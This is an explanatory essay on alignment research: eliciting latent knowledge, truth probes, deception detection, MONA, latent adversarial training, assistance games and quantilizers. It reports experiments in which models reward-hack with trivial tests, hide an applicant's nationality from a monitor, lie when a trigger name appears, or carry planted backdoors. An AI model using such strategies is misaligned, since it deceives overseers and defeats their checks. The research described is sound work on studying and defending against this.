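In December 2021, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Scientist AI only partly solves. ARC's first report on ELK was purely theoretical, but most experiments since then have used probes. ARC wanted a method that could not fail, while people training probes usually ask how often a method works.

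### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. The system searches through many sequences, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

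Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera would look as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not want to depend on an arms race between the owners' sensors and their own AI.

The predictor must have some internal record of the theft, or it could not predict what the tampered camera will show. The owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language.

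The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on the harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
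- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In simple scenes the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. When a plan would fool a person, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If people mislabel even a few training scenes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

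### Builder and breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor thinks, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that this scenario is inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. If the scenario is consistent, the builder needs a new proposal.

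They gave two reasons for such a strict rule. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another. Testing an idea on paper is also much quicker than building it. But the breaker must show a clear failure, in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple factual question even though it has the right answer.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and supply the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies this observer would lose points. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, would do perfectly in training and still miss an attack based on physics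 that no person knows.

The builder next proposed teaching people that physics with the help of AI assistants, which debate might keep honest. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that debate, or a similar method, worked as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replied that training a network to make good predictions might still be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than any process of experiment and explanation. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could cost far less to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The vault's AI could then know things that even the best-taught human did not, unless the owners spent far more on teaching people than on training the AI, and ARC wanted a solution that cost only a little extra.

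Since the two reporters can give identical answers throughout training, ARC also considered penalties on how a reporter reaches its answers. Three of the proposals were:

| Penalty | Why it might favour the direct translator | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary | A predictor that thinks in atoms may need an enormous dictionary, while the model of a human stays the same size |
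| Computing time | The predictor has already done the work, so the translator can look up the answer | Imitating a person may be quick if the training questions are not too hard |
| Inconsistency | In two nearly identical scenes, a simulator may report tampering only in the one where people could notice it | A reporter could learn to look consistent under every check that people can apply |

ARC did not consider all these replies decisive and called the one about consistency far from watertight. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

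### A contest, then a search for explanations

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Prize-winning proposals survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then described new ones. ARC had already considered most of the approaches.

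One winning idea was to penalise reporters for abrupt changes of answer. Suppose a thief makes several attempts, putting a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record it going up. A human simulator would report the theft on every attempt except the last, when it would say that the diamond is safe. A direct translator would treat the last two attempts alike, because nearly the same thing happened in both.

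Defining when two situations are nearly the same is difficult. The natural definition is that the predictor's activations for them are close together. But a predictor might describe the world in something like sentences, where the small change of adding the word "not" can describe a very different world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly.

Another group of proposals rewarded the reporter when a second AI could use its answers for some other task. Honest answers should be useful for this, but the reporter could also use its answers as a code. It could answer questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, in whatever way passes the most information to the second AI.

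By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had moved to a different strategy, which *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes. The new method would start from scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, and find an explanation of how the network's weights produce the prediction that it appears. The explanation might be that light reflects from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. For a new scene, the method would check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the picture looks the same but the explanation no longer applies, so the method would raise an alarm. It would do this without translating the predictor's knowledge or identifying what went wrong.

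Nobody had a satisfactory definition of "explanation". ARC spent much of 2022 trying to write one, using arguments that are weaker than proofs and that new information can overturn. By the end, this work took up about a third of its research. Another third went into detecting anomalies, assuming a good explanation was available. ARC also worked on how to find explanations, though it thought there was a good chance this was impossible.

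The easier test problems suggested to other researchers included detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted in a model during training, that makes it behave differently. The task is to recognise an input that contains the trigger by the unusual way the model processes it. The theoretical work changed direction in 2022 but continued, and in 2024 Christiano and three colleagues published *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which formalises the task as a game between an attacker who plants a trigger and a defender who tries to spot it.

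### Probes are older than the problem

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's.

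Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016, five years before ARC's report, as a way to study what each layer of a network computes. Researchers later used probes to detect many properties, such as the grammar of a sentence, and ELK gave them a new reason to probe for truth.

EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, notes that the usual way to find out what a model has learned is some variation on asking it. A probe of the model's activations can give a different result. If a model answers that a statement is true while its activations look like those it has for false statements, an overseer has a reason to investigate.

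A probe usually learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, and there are no reliable labels for questions people can't answer. A probe trained on easy statements has the same problem as ARC's reporter, because it may detect either the model's own estimate of what is true or an estimate of what people would say.

### Searching for truth without labels

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which presented a way to train probes without labels. A LessWrong review, *Article review discovering latent knowledge*, immediately welcomed it as a new approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Burns wrote in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, that such methods might eventually recover beliefs that go beyond what people know.

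Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record its activations.
3. Remove the average difference between the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions.
4. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities fit together.

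If p<sub>+</sub> is the probability for the "Yes" version and p<sub>−</sub> the probability for the "No" version, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

[p<sub>+</sub> − (1 − p<sub>−</sub>)]<sup>2</sup> + [min(p<sub>+</sub>, p<sub>−</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always outputs 50%. The second term is small only when at least one probability is close to zero, so it penalises that probe.

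| p<sub>+</sub> | p<sub>−</sub> | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p<sub>+</sub> and 1 − p<sub>−</sub>. For the probe in the top row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is probably yes. The probe in the bottom row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but identifying the true group requires outside information, such as one question whose answer is known.

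Step 3 is meant to stop a probe from relying only on the last word. Without this step, a probe could assign a probability of one to every "Yes" version and zero to every "No" version, and so reach zero loss without learning anything about truth.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. It was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly, and its accuracy varied half as much with the wording of the prompt. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to give wrong answers.

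This last result bears most directly on ELK, but it is weaker than it sounds. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the misleading prompts clearly reduced the accuracy of only one of the six models. The other five kept answering correctly, so their results don't test whether CCS can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one.

### What else satisfies the loss

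Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model to be as consistent across negation as truth is. Much of the criticism of their work was about this expectation.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, thought the research was promising but the enthusiasm for it excessive. He found that random, untrained linear probes were about 75% accurate on some of the easier sets of questions. For most sets, more than 20 other probes were about as accurate as the one CCS found, and each used entirely different information from the activations. CCS had therefore not identified a unique place where the model stores its beliefs. It also performed poorly on GPT-style models, which predict text one word at a time. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, investigated why and reproduced an improvement made by EleutherAI researchers.

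In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had been keen to use CCS, published a more fundamental objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss just as well as knowledge does. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of one and the "No" version zero whenever the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The loss would be zero because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero.

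The proof doesn't show that training will find such a rule, since a probe can use only what it can read from the activations. In one of the experiments that tested this, the researchers added a random word to each text, and the probes tended to detect which word had been added.

One experiment introduced a character called Alice, who is against capitalism and always answers questions about companies wrongly but everything else correctly. About half of the probes learned to track Alice's view instead of the truth, according to a co-author's talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Alice's opinions are as consistent as the truth, because if she says yes to a question, she doesn't also say no to it.

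Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods pick out whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. CCS also made nearly the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, so its special loss function seemed to contribute little. The researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same is true of consistency-based methods in general.

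Step 3 of CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the last word, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this by grouping examples with similar activations and then subtracting the average difference within each group, which removes many distracting features. The method doesn't separate what the model itself treats as true from what some character would say.

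The objection matters for ELK because the human simulator is a character like Alice. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so an accurate model of human opinion would also have a low loss. ARC had raised a similar worry a year before CCS, suggesting that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. Consistency can still rule out some bad probes, but choosing among the rest requires another source of information.

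A probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers without having found hidden knowledge. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a typical case in which a model is about 70% accurate when asked and about 75% accurate when probed. The research behind the talk found that many such gaps arise because probes handle uncertain cases better. If the model's activations lean slightly towards the right answer and its output leans slightly the other way, that is hardly enough to say that the model knows the answer and is withholding it.

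### Models that lie when Bob asks

To test whether a probe finds knowledge that a model leaves out of its answers, researchers need a model known to have the right answer but give the wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models by training language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise.

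The researchers trained the probes on prompts without Bob, where the labels were reliable, and then tested whether they could identify the right answer in prompts with Bob. This copies the structure of ELK, in which people can reliably label only some cases. The researchers also trained probes on easy questions alone and tested them on hard ones.

Linear probes usually reported the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. A plausible reason is that the model computes the correct answer first and applies Bob's error in later layers.

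Mallen and colleagues measured how reliably a method ranks true statements above false ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The model's own answers score much lower when Bob is in the prompt. The best method, a supervised probe that uses both versions of each question, recovered 89% of the difference. For instance, if the model scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.1 with him, the probe would score about 0.81 on Bob's questions. The probe recovered 75% on questions harder than those in its training.

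They also tried a simple form of ARC's anomaly detection, which flags questions the model processes in an unusual way. It scored 0.95 on the same kind of scale at separating untruthful from normal behaviour.

These results are much better than those for CCS, and the best probe used labels. They show that a probe trained on trusted answers can work on untrusted ones, which ARC's breaker had said was possible but not guaranteed. But the lies were easy to tell apart from honest answers because the model had been deliberately trained to lie when it saw a particular word. A model that had learned to mislead people in pursuit of its own goals might not represent the truth as clearly in its middle layers.

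Another 2023 project was closer to ELK's original vault example. Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built test sets for detecting measurement tampering, in which a method has to tell whether an event really happened or whether something only made all the measurements indicate that it did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites these test sets as benchmarks for ELK.

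### Deception and secrets

Much of the work since 2025 looks for signs that a model is deceiving someone, which may be easier than reading its beliefs on every subject. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest responses. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a Llama model that hides its insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

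The researchers nevertheless considered this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason for caution is the number of false alarms. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so someone would have to review roughly 100 non-deceptive responses for every deceptive one. That may be acceptable if a second, more resource-intensive check can sort through the alarms.

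In October 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues tested other ways to uncover what a model conceals. They trained models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that made sense only if the user was a woman, but would not admit to knowing the user's sex. A language model acting as an auditor then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Some tools read activations, but a much simpler one worked best in most tests. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, which often revealed the secret.

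This counts against the view that eliciting knowledge requires access to a model's internals. But these models had only a little training on top of their ordinary tendency to answer questions. ARC was worried about reporters that have no tendency to tell the truth on hard questions, and a clever prompt would not help with those.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues took a more ambitious approach in December 2025 with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A user can ask an activation oracle an open question, whereas an ordinary probe gives only a number. Friedl and colleagues classify both this method and Mallen and colleagues' method as ways to predict a language model's beliefs.

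An activation oracle is very close to ARC's original reporter, since it reads a network's internal state and answers in ordinary language. It therefore has the same weakness. It is trained on questions with known answers, which doesn't guarantee that it will translate the internal state rather than guess something plausible when nobody knows the answer. It is also far more flexible than a linear probe, which makes it more useful but also more able to work out its own answer.

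### What good behaviour cannot settle

Friedl and colleagues turned ARC's original argument into a theorem. They define an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable one, and as truthful if it is correct. A football referee who repeats a rare mistake by linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful. The two coincide for systems that are capable enough and have enough information, so rewarding correct answers is a sensible way to encourage honesty when someone can check the answers.

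The problem comes from the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator would believe. This generalizes ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person.

They prove two results, one of which covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern. Suppose a reviewer always approves programs with a certain kind of bug. The system gets the most reward by calling those programs correct, so every system that gets the maximum reward in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system that can't predict them may still do best by saying what it believes.

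The other result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, the reviewer might label 10,000 short programs, all correctly. One system aims to say whether a program works, and another aims to say whether the reviewer would think it works. Both give the same 10,000 answers and earn the same reward, but they differ on a program with a flaw too subtle for the reviewer to notice. A training method that selects systems only by their reward in training could produce either one, so it cannot guarantee an honest system.

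This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that a dishonest system is possible but not how likely one is. The way networks learn might favour honest systems, as ARC also recognised in 2021. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That removes the mismatch between human and machine concepts that ARC thought might be a large part of the difficulty, although an impossibility theorem is if anything more striking when it holds in the easier case. They add that their results apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

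Methods that use a model's internals can fall outside the theorem, which covers only training that does not distinguish between equally successful systems. Two systems can give the same 10,000 answers but compute them in different ways. Training that takes the computation into account could favor a system that works out whether the program runs over one that works out what the reviewer will think. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback but do not prove it would succeed. Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe might teach it to compute answers in a way that the probe misreads.

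Access to activations is not enough, because ARC's reporter had full access to the predictor's activations and training it on labelled answers still left two candidates with the same score. A method has to choose between them using something other than their answers. A linear probe does this to a small extent, because it can express only very simple readings of the activations. That helps if the model's representation of what is true is simpler to read than its representation of what people believe. The complexity penalty that ARC considered in 2021 relied on the same assumption. ARC's counterexample was a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours, but today's language models may not be such predictors, since they learned from human text.

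## Which other old proposals came back, and which did not?

Researchers have done a lot of later work on debate, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and the oracle idea behind Scientist AI. They have done less on other proposals from the same years. Later work resembles iterated amplification, approval-directed agents, relaxed adversarial training and assistance games, though sometimes only loosely. Quantilizers, impact measures and market making have led to much less work on language models.

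### Iterated amplification

Christiano and Amodei, two of the three people who proposed debate, published another answer to the same problem in the same year. A person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method that repeats four steps:

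1. A person receives a question and asks several easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only what the person could answer alone. Once the model can handle simple subquestions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those next. If all goes well, the finished model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the answers to subquestions, rather than defined by an outside score.

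The experiments used five kinds of algorithmic puzzle. In one, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model must find where a given number ends up after as many as 64 moves. A question about 40 moves can be split into two questions about 20, with the second starting from the answer to the first. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

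These results show that the training process can be stable and efficient but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, they don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's human debates later gave some reason to doubt that people can.

The closest later relative of amplification is process supervision, which rewards individual steps in a model's work as well as, or instead of, the final result. Like amplification, it replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit Uesato and colleagues with proposing step-level supervision in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues with studying it further in 2023.

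Process supervision and amplification have little else in common. Process supervision requires a person or model that can already judge each step, whereas amplification was supposed to let the overseer handle harder tasks as the model improved. The steps also play a different role in amplification, which uses them only to produce training data, and the finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way. Process supervision therefore revives at most one part of amplification, and researchers could easily have arrived at it without the 2018 work.

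### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano proposed an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would most approve of, rather than the one with the best measured outcome. Such an agent can still serve long-term aims, because an overseer may approve of an action for its later benefits. But the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no reason to carry out a plan the overseer wouldn't understand.

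Farquhar and colleagues built a training method around a similar idea and called it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of present and future rewards, so an early action can pay off by making later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each action only on

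r<sub>MONA</sub> = r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>,

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. The model earned a reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and if the program passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but failed better ones that the researchers had held back. With MONA and the same feedback, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

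In another experiment, the model decided on invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the rigged data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect the hidden nationality in either summary. The MONA model made about as many correct decisions as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality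 did not affect its performance.

The protection disappeared when the approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the fixed copy. Consequence invariance, Bengio's rule for training Scientist AI, guards against a similar problem.

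MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, a model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the expected outputs, or mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems. Their language-model tests had only two steps per episode, and they tested longer sequences only in a small gridworld.

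MONA has a fairly strong link to the 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Farquhar and colleagues describe those agents as having "a similar conceptual target" and present their contribution as making it precise enough to test. It is harder to show that the idea was dormant before MONA, since they also cite decoupled approval, a related method from 2020. MONA alone would also be too little to count as sustained work.

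### Relaxed adversarial training

MONA removes a reason to misbehave, but a model might still misbehave in situations its training never covered. The usual remedy is adversarial training, where an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the model then trains on them. This works only for failures the adversary can trigger. If a model misbehaves only after reading a secret password, the adversary would have to guess it.

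In 2019 Christiano and Hubinger wrote posts about relaxing the adversary's task so that it could describe a kind of situation, such as "the password has appeared", instead of producing a complete input. An overseer would then assess how the model would behave, which is difficult because nobody can construct the situation.

Latent adversarial training avoids this by changing the model's internal activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote the training objective as

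min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>δ</sub> L(g(f(x<sub>i</sub>) + δ), y<sub>i</sub>), with the size of δ at most ε.

Here f is the early part of the network, g is the rest, y<sub>i</sub> is the correct output for input x<sub>i</sub>, and L measures the error. The adversary picks the small change δ to the activations that makes the error largest, and training adjusts the weights θ to keep that error small. Ordinary adversarial training adds δ to the input x<sub>i</sub> instead. Many internal states don't correspond to any real input, so the adversary can search more widely than it could by changing inputs.

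To test this, the researchers planted backdoors in several models, then trained them further on clean data that didn't contain the triggers. For an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attacks. Training with latent attacks improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a patch on the image. The advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the image, and about 1% for a text classifier.

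In text generation with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model, latent adversarial training removed planted backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, each method entrenched a backdoor further. Casper and colleagues also found latent adversarial training less predictable and harder to set up, and they didn't test whether it stops users from persuading a model to ignore its safety training.

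They suggested aiming the latent attacks at specific harmful outputs in future work. Researchers did this later in 2024, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), a follow-up study of how models refuse harmful requests. Several groups have therefore extended the method.

Casper and colleagues thank Christiano and Hubinger for their 2019 posts and Adam Jermyn for one from 2022. These alignment posts contributed the method's aim of catching failures nobody can trigger. A technique came from computer vision, where researchers were already training against latent attacks in 2018, mainly to make image classifiers more robust with less computation. Training against small changes to one layer does not provide the guarantees about worst-case behavior that Christiano sought in his 2019 post, *Worst-case guarantees*.

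### Assistance games

Assistance games are based on the idea that an AI system should be unsure what its user wants. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person does. Because the reward depends on the person's actual goal, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person into a good rating. It also has a reason to ask questions when the goal is unclear. Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described them in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

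The games stayed small because planning while uncertain about the goal takes a huge amount of computation, and because the assistant needs a realistic model of how people behave. Most experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a gridworld.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant in the building game Minecraft to help a player build a house from a blueprint that only the player can see. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed or broke early in training were wrong and each mistake lost it a point. The new method trains a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, then uses search to plan with those predictions.

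The researchers needed a simulated player to train the assistant. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, then created the simulated player by combining imitation of these people with planning. The table compares the resulting assistant with one that learned by imitating an expert human helper. Real players rated the helpers from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Actions by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the helper | Rating by real players |
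|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Trained by assistance game | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Players particularly liked that the assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the other misplaced ones. The comparison leaves out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to replace, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought it didn't fit the game. A blueprint is also a far more precise goal than most people have when they ask for help.

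Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to do the same with language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge the result against the task description. Researchers now train assistants in a similar way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of such work and studies how the choice of simulated user affects the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant improved with every simulated user and source of reward that the researchers tried.

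But the rewards in that experiment came either from the simulated user or from a judge that assessed each reply based on the conversation so far. The training resembles an assistance game in form, but an assistant could still earn a reward by fooling the simulated user. The main safety argument for assistance games was that they would prevent this.

Theoretical work on assistance games has also continued. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly. Each of the person's actions is useful in itself and also gives the assistant information about what the person wants, so the two have to develop a kind of code. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to do this fairly well. In the long run, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,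 of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Over T rounds, the pair's total shortfall from this 63% grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total grows as T<sup>1/2</sup>, and the average reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which real users won't do.

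Assistance games have a stronger link to their origin than the other proposals. Stuart Russell, who argued in 2019 that they could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, is an author of both the 2025 Minecraft paper and the 2026 theory. However, they are a poor example of a revival, because small experiments and theory appeared throughout the period and the Minecraft paper scaled up that work.

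### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random among high-scoring actions instead of picking the best-scoring one. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a careful person might make. It scores these actions and draws one from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action was in the base distribution.

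This limits the damage from a bad scoring rule. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is disastrous and gets the highest score. A system that always picks the top score would choose that plan whenever it considered it, but the quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

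Theorists continued to work on quantilization. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied it to agents whose reward signal is faulty, Ryan Carey examined its usefulness against reward hacking in 2019, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gave a cleaner definition. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also cites Taylor's paper. However, three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no paper that tests a quantilizer by name on a language model.

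Methods similar to quantilization are common under other names. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit, and the language model supplies the base distribution sought in *Embedded Agency*. The limit is useful only if the language model rarely produces disastrous answers to begin with.

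Most research on best-of-N addresses a more ordinary problem. As N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls, because the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the scoring model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods and gives a way to find when to stop. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, which the scoring model is likely to misjudge.

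Another option is to pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, which is close to Taylor's proposal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of this with 75 candidates on models that turn images and instructions into actions. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scoring error, and the researchers considered the benefit modest.

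### Impact measures

An impact measure penalises a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room and there is a vase in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it has no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure impact. Relative reachability penalises actions that make it harder to reach other states of the world, such as one with an intact vase. Attainable utility preservation gives the system a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. The system then maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where the designers choose λ.

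The choice of λ can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the route through the vase has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.8, and the route around it has a reward of 9 and a penalty of 0.1. Each route's score is its reward minus λ times its penalty. If λ is 5, the robot goes around the vase, because that route scores 8.5 and the route through it scores 6. If λ is 1, the robot breaks the vase, because going through scores 9.2 and going around scores 8.9.

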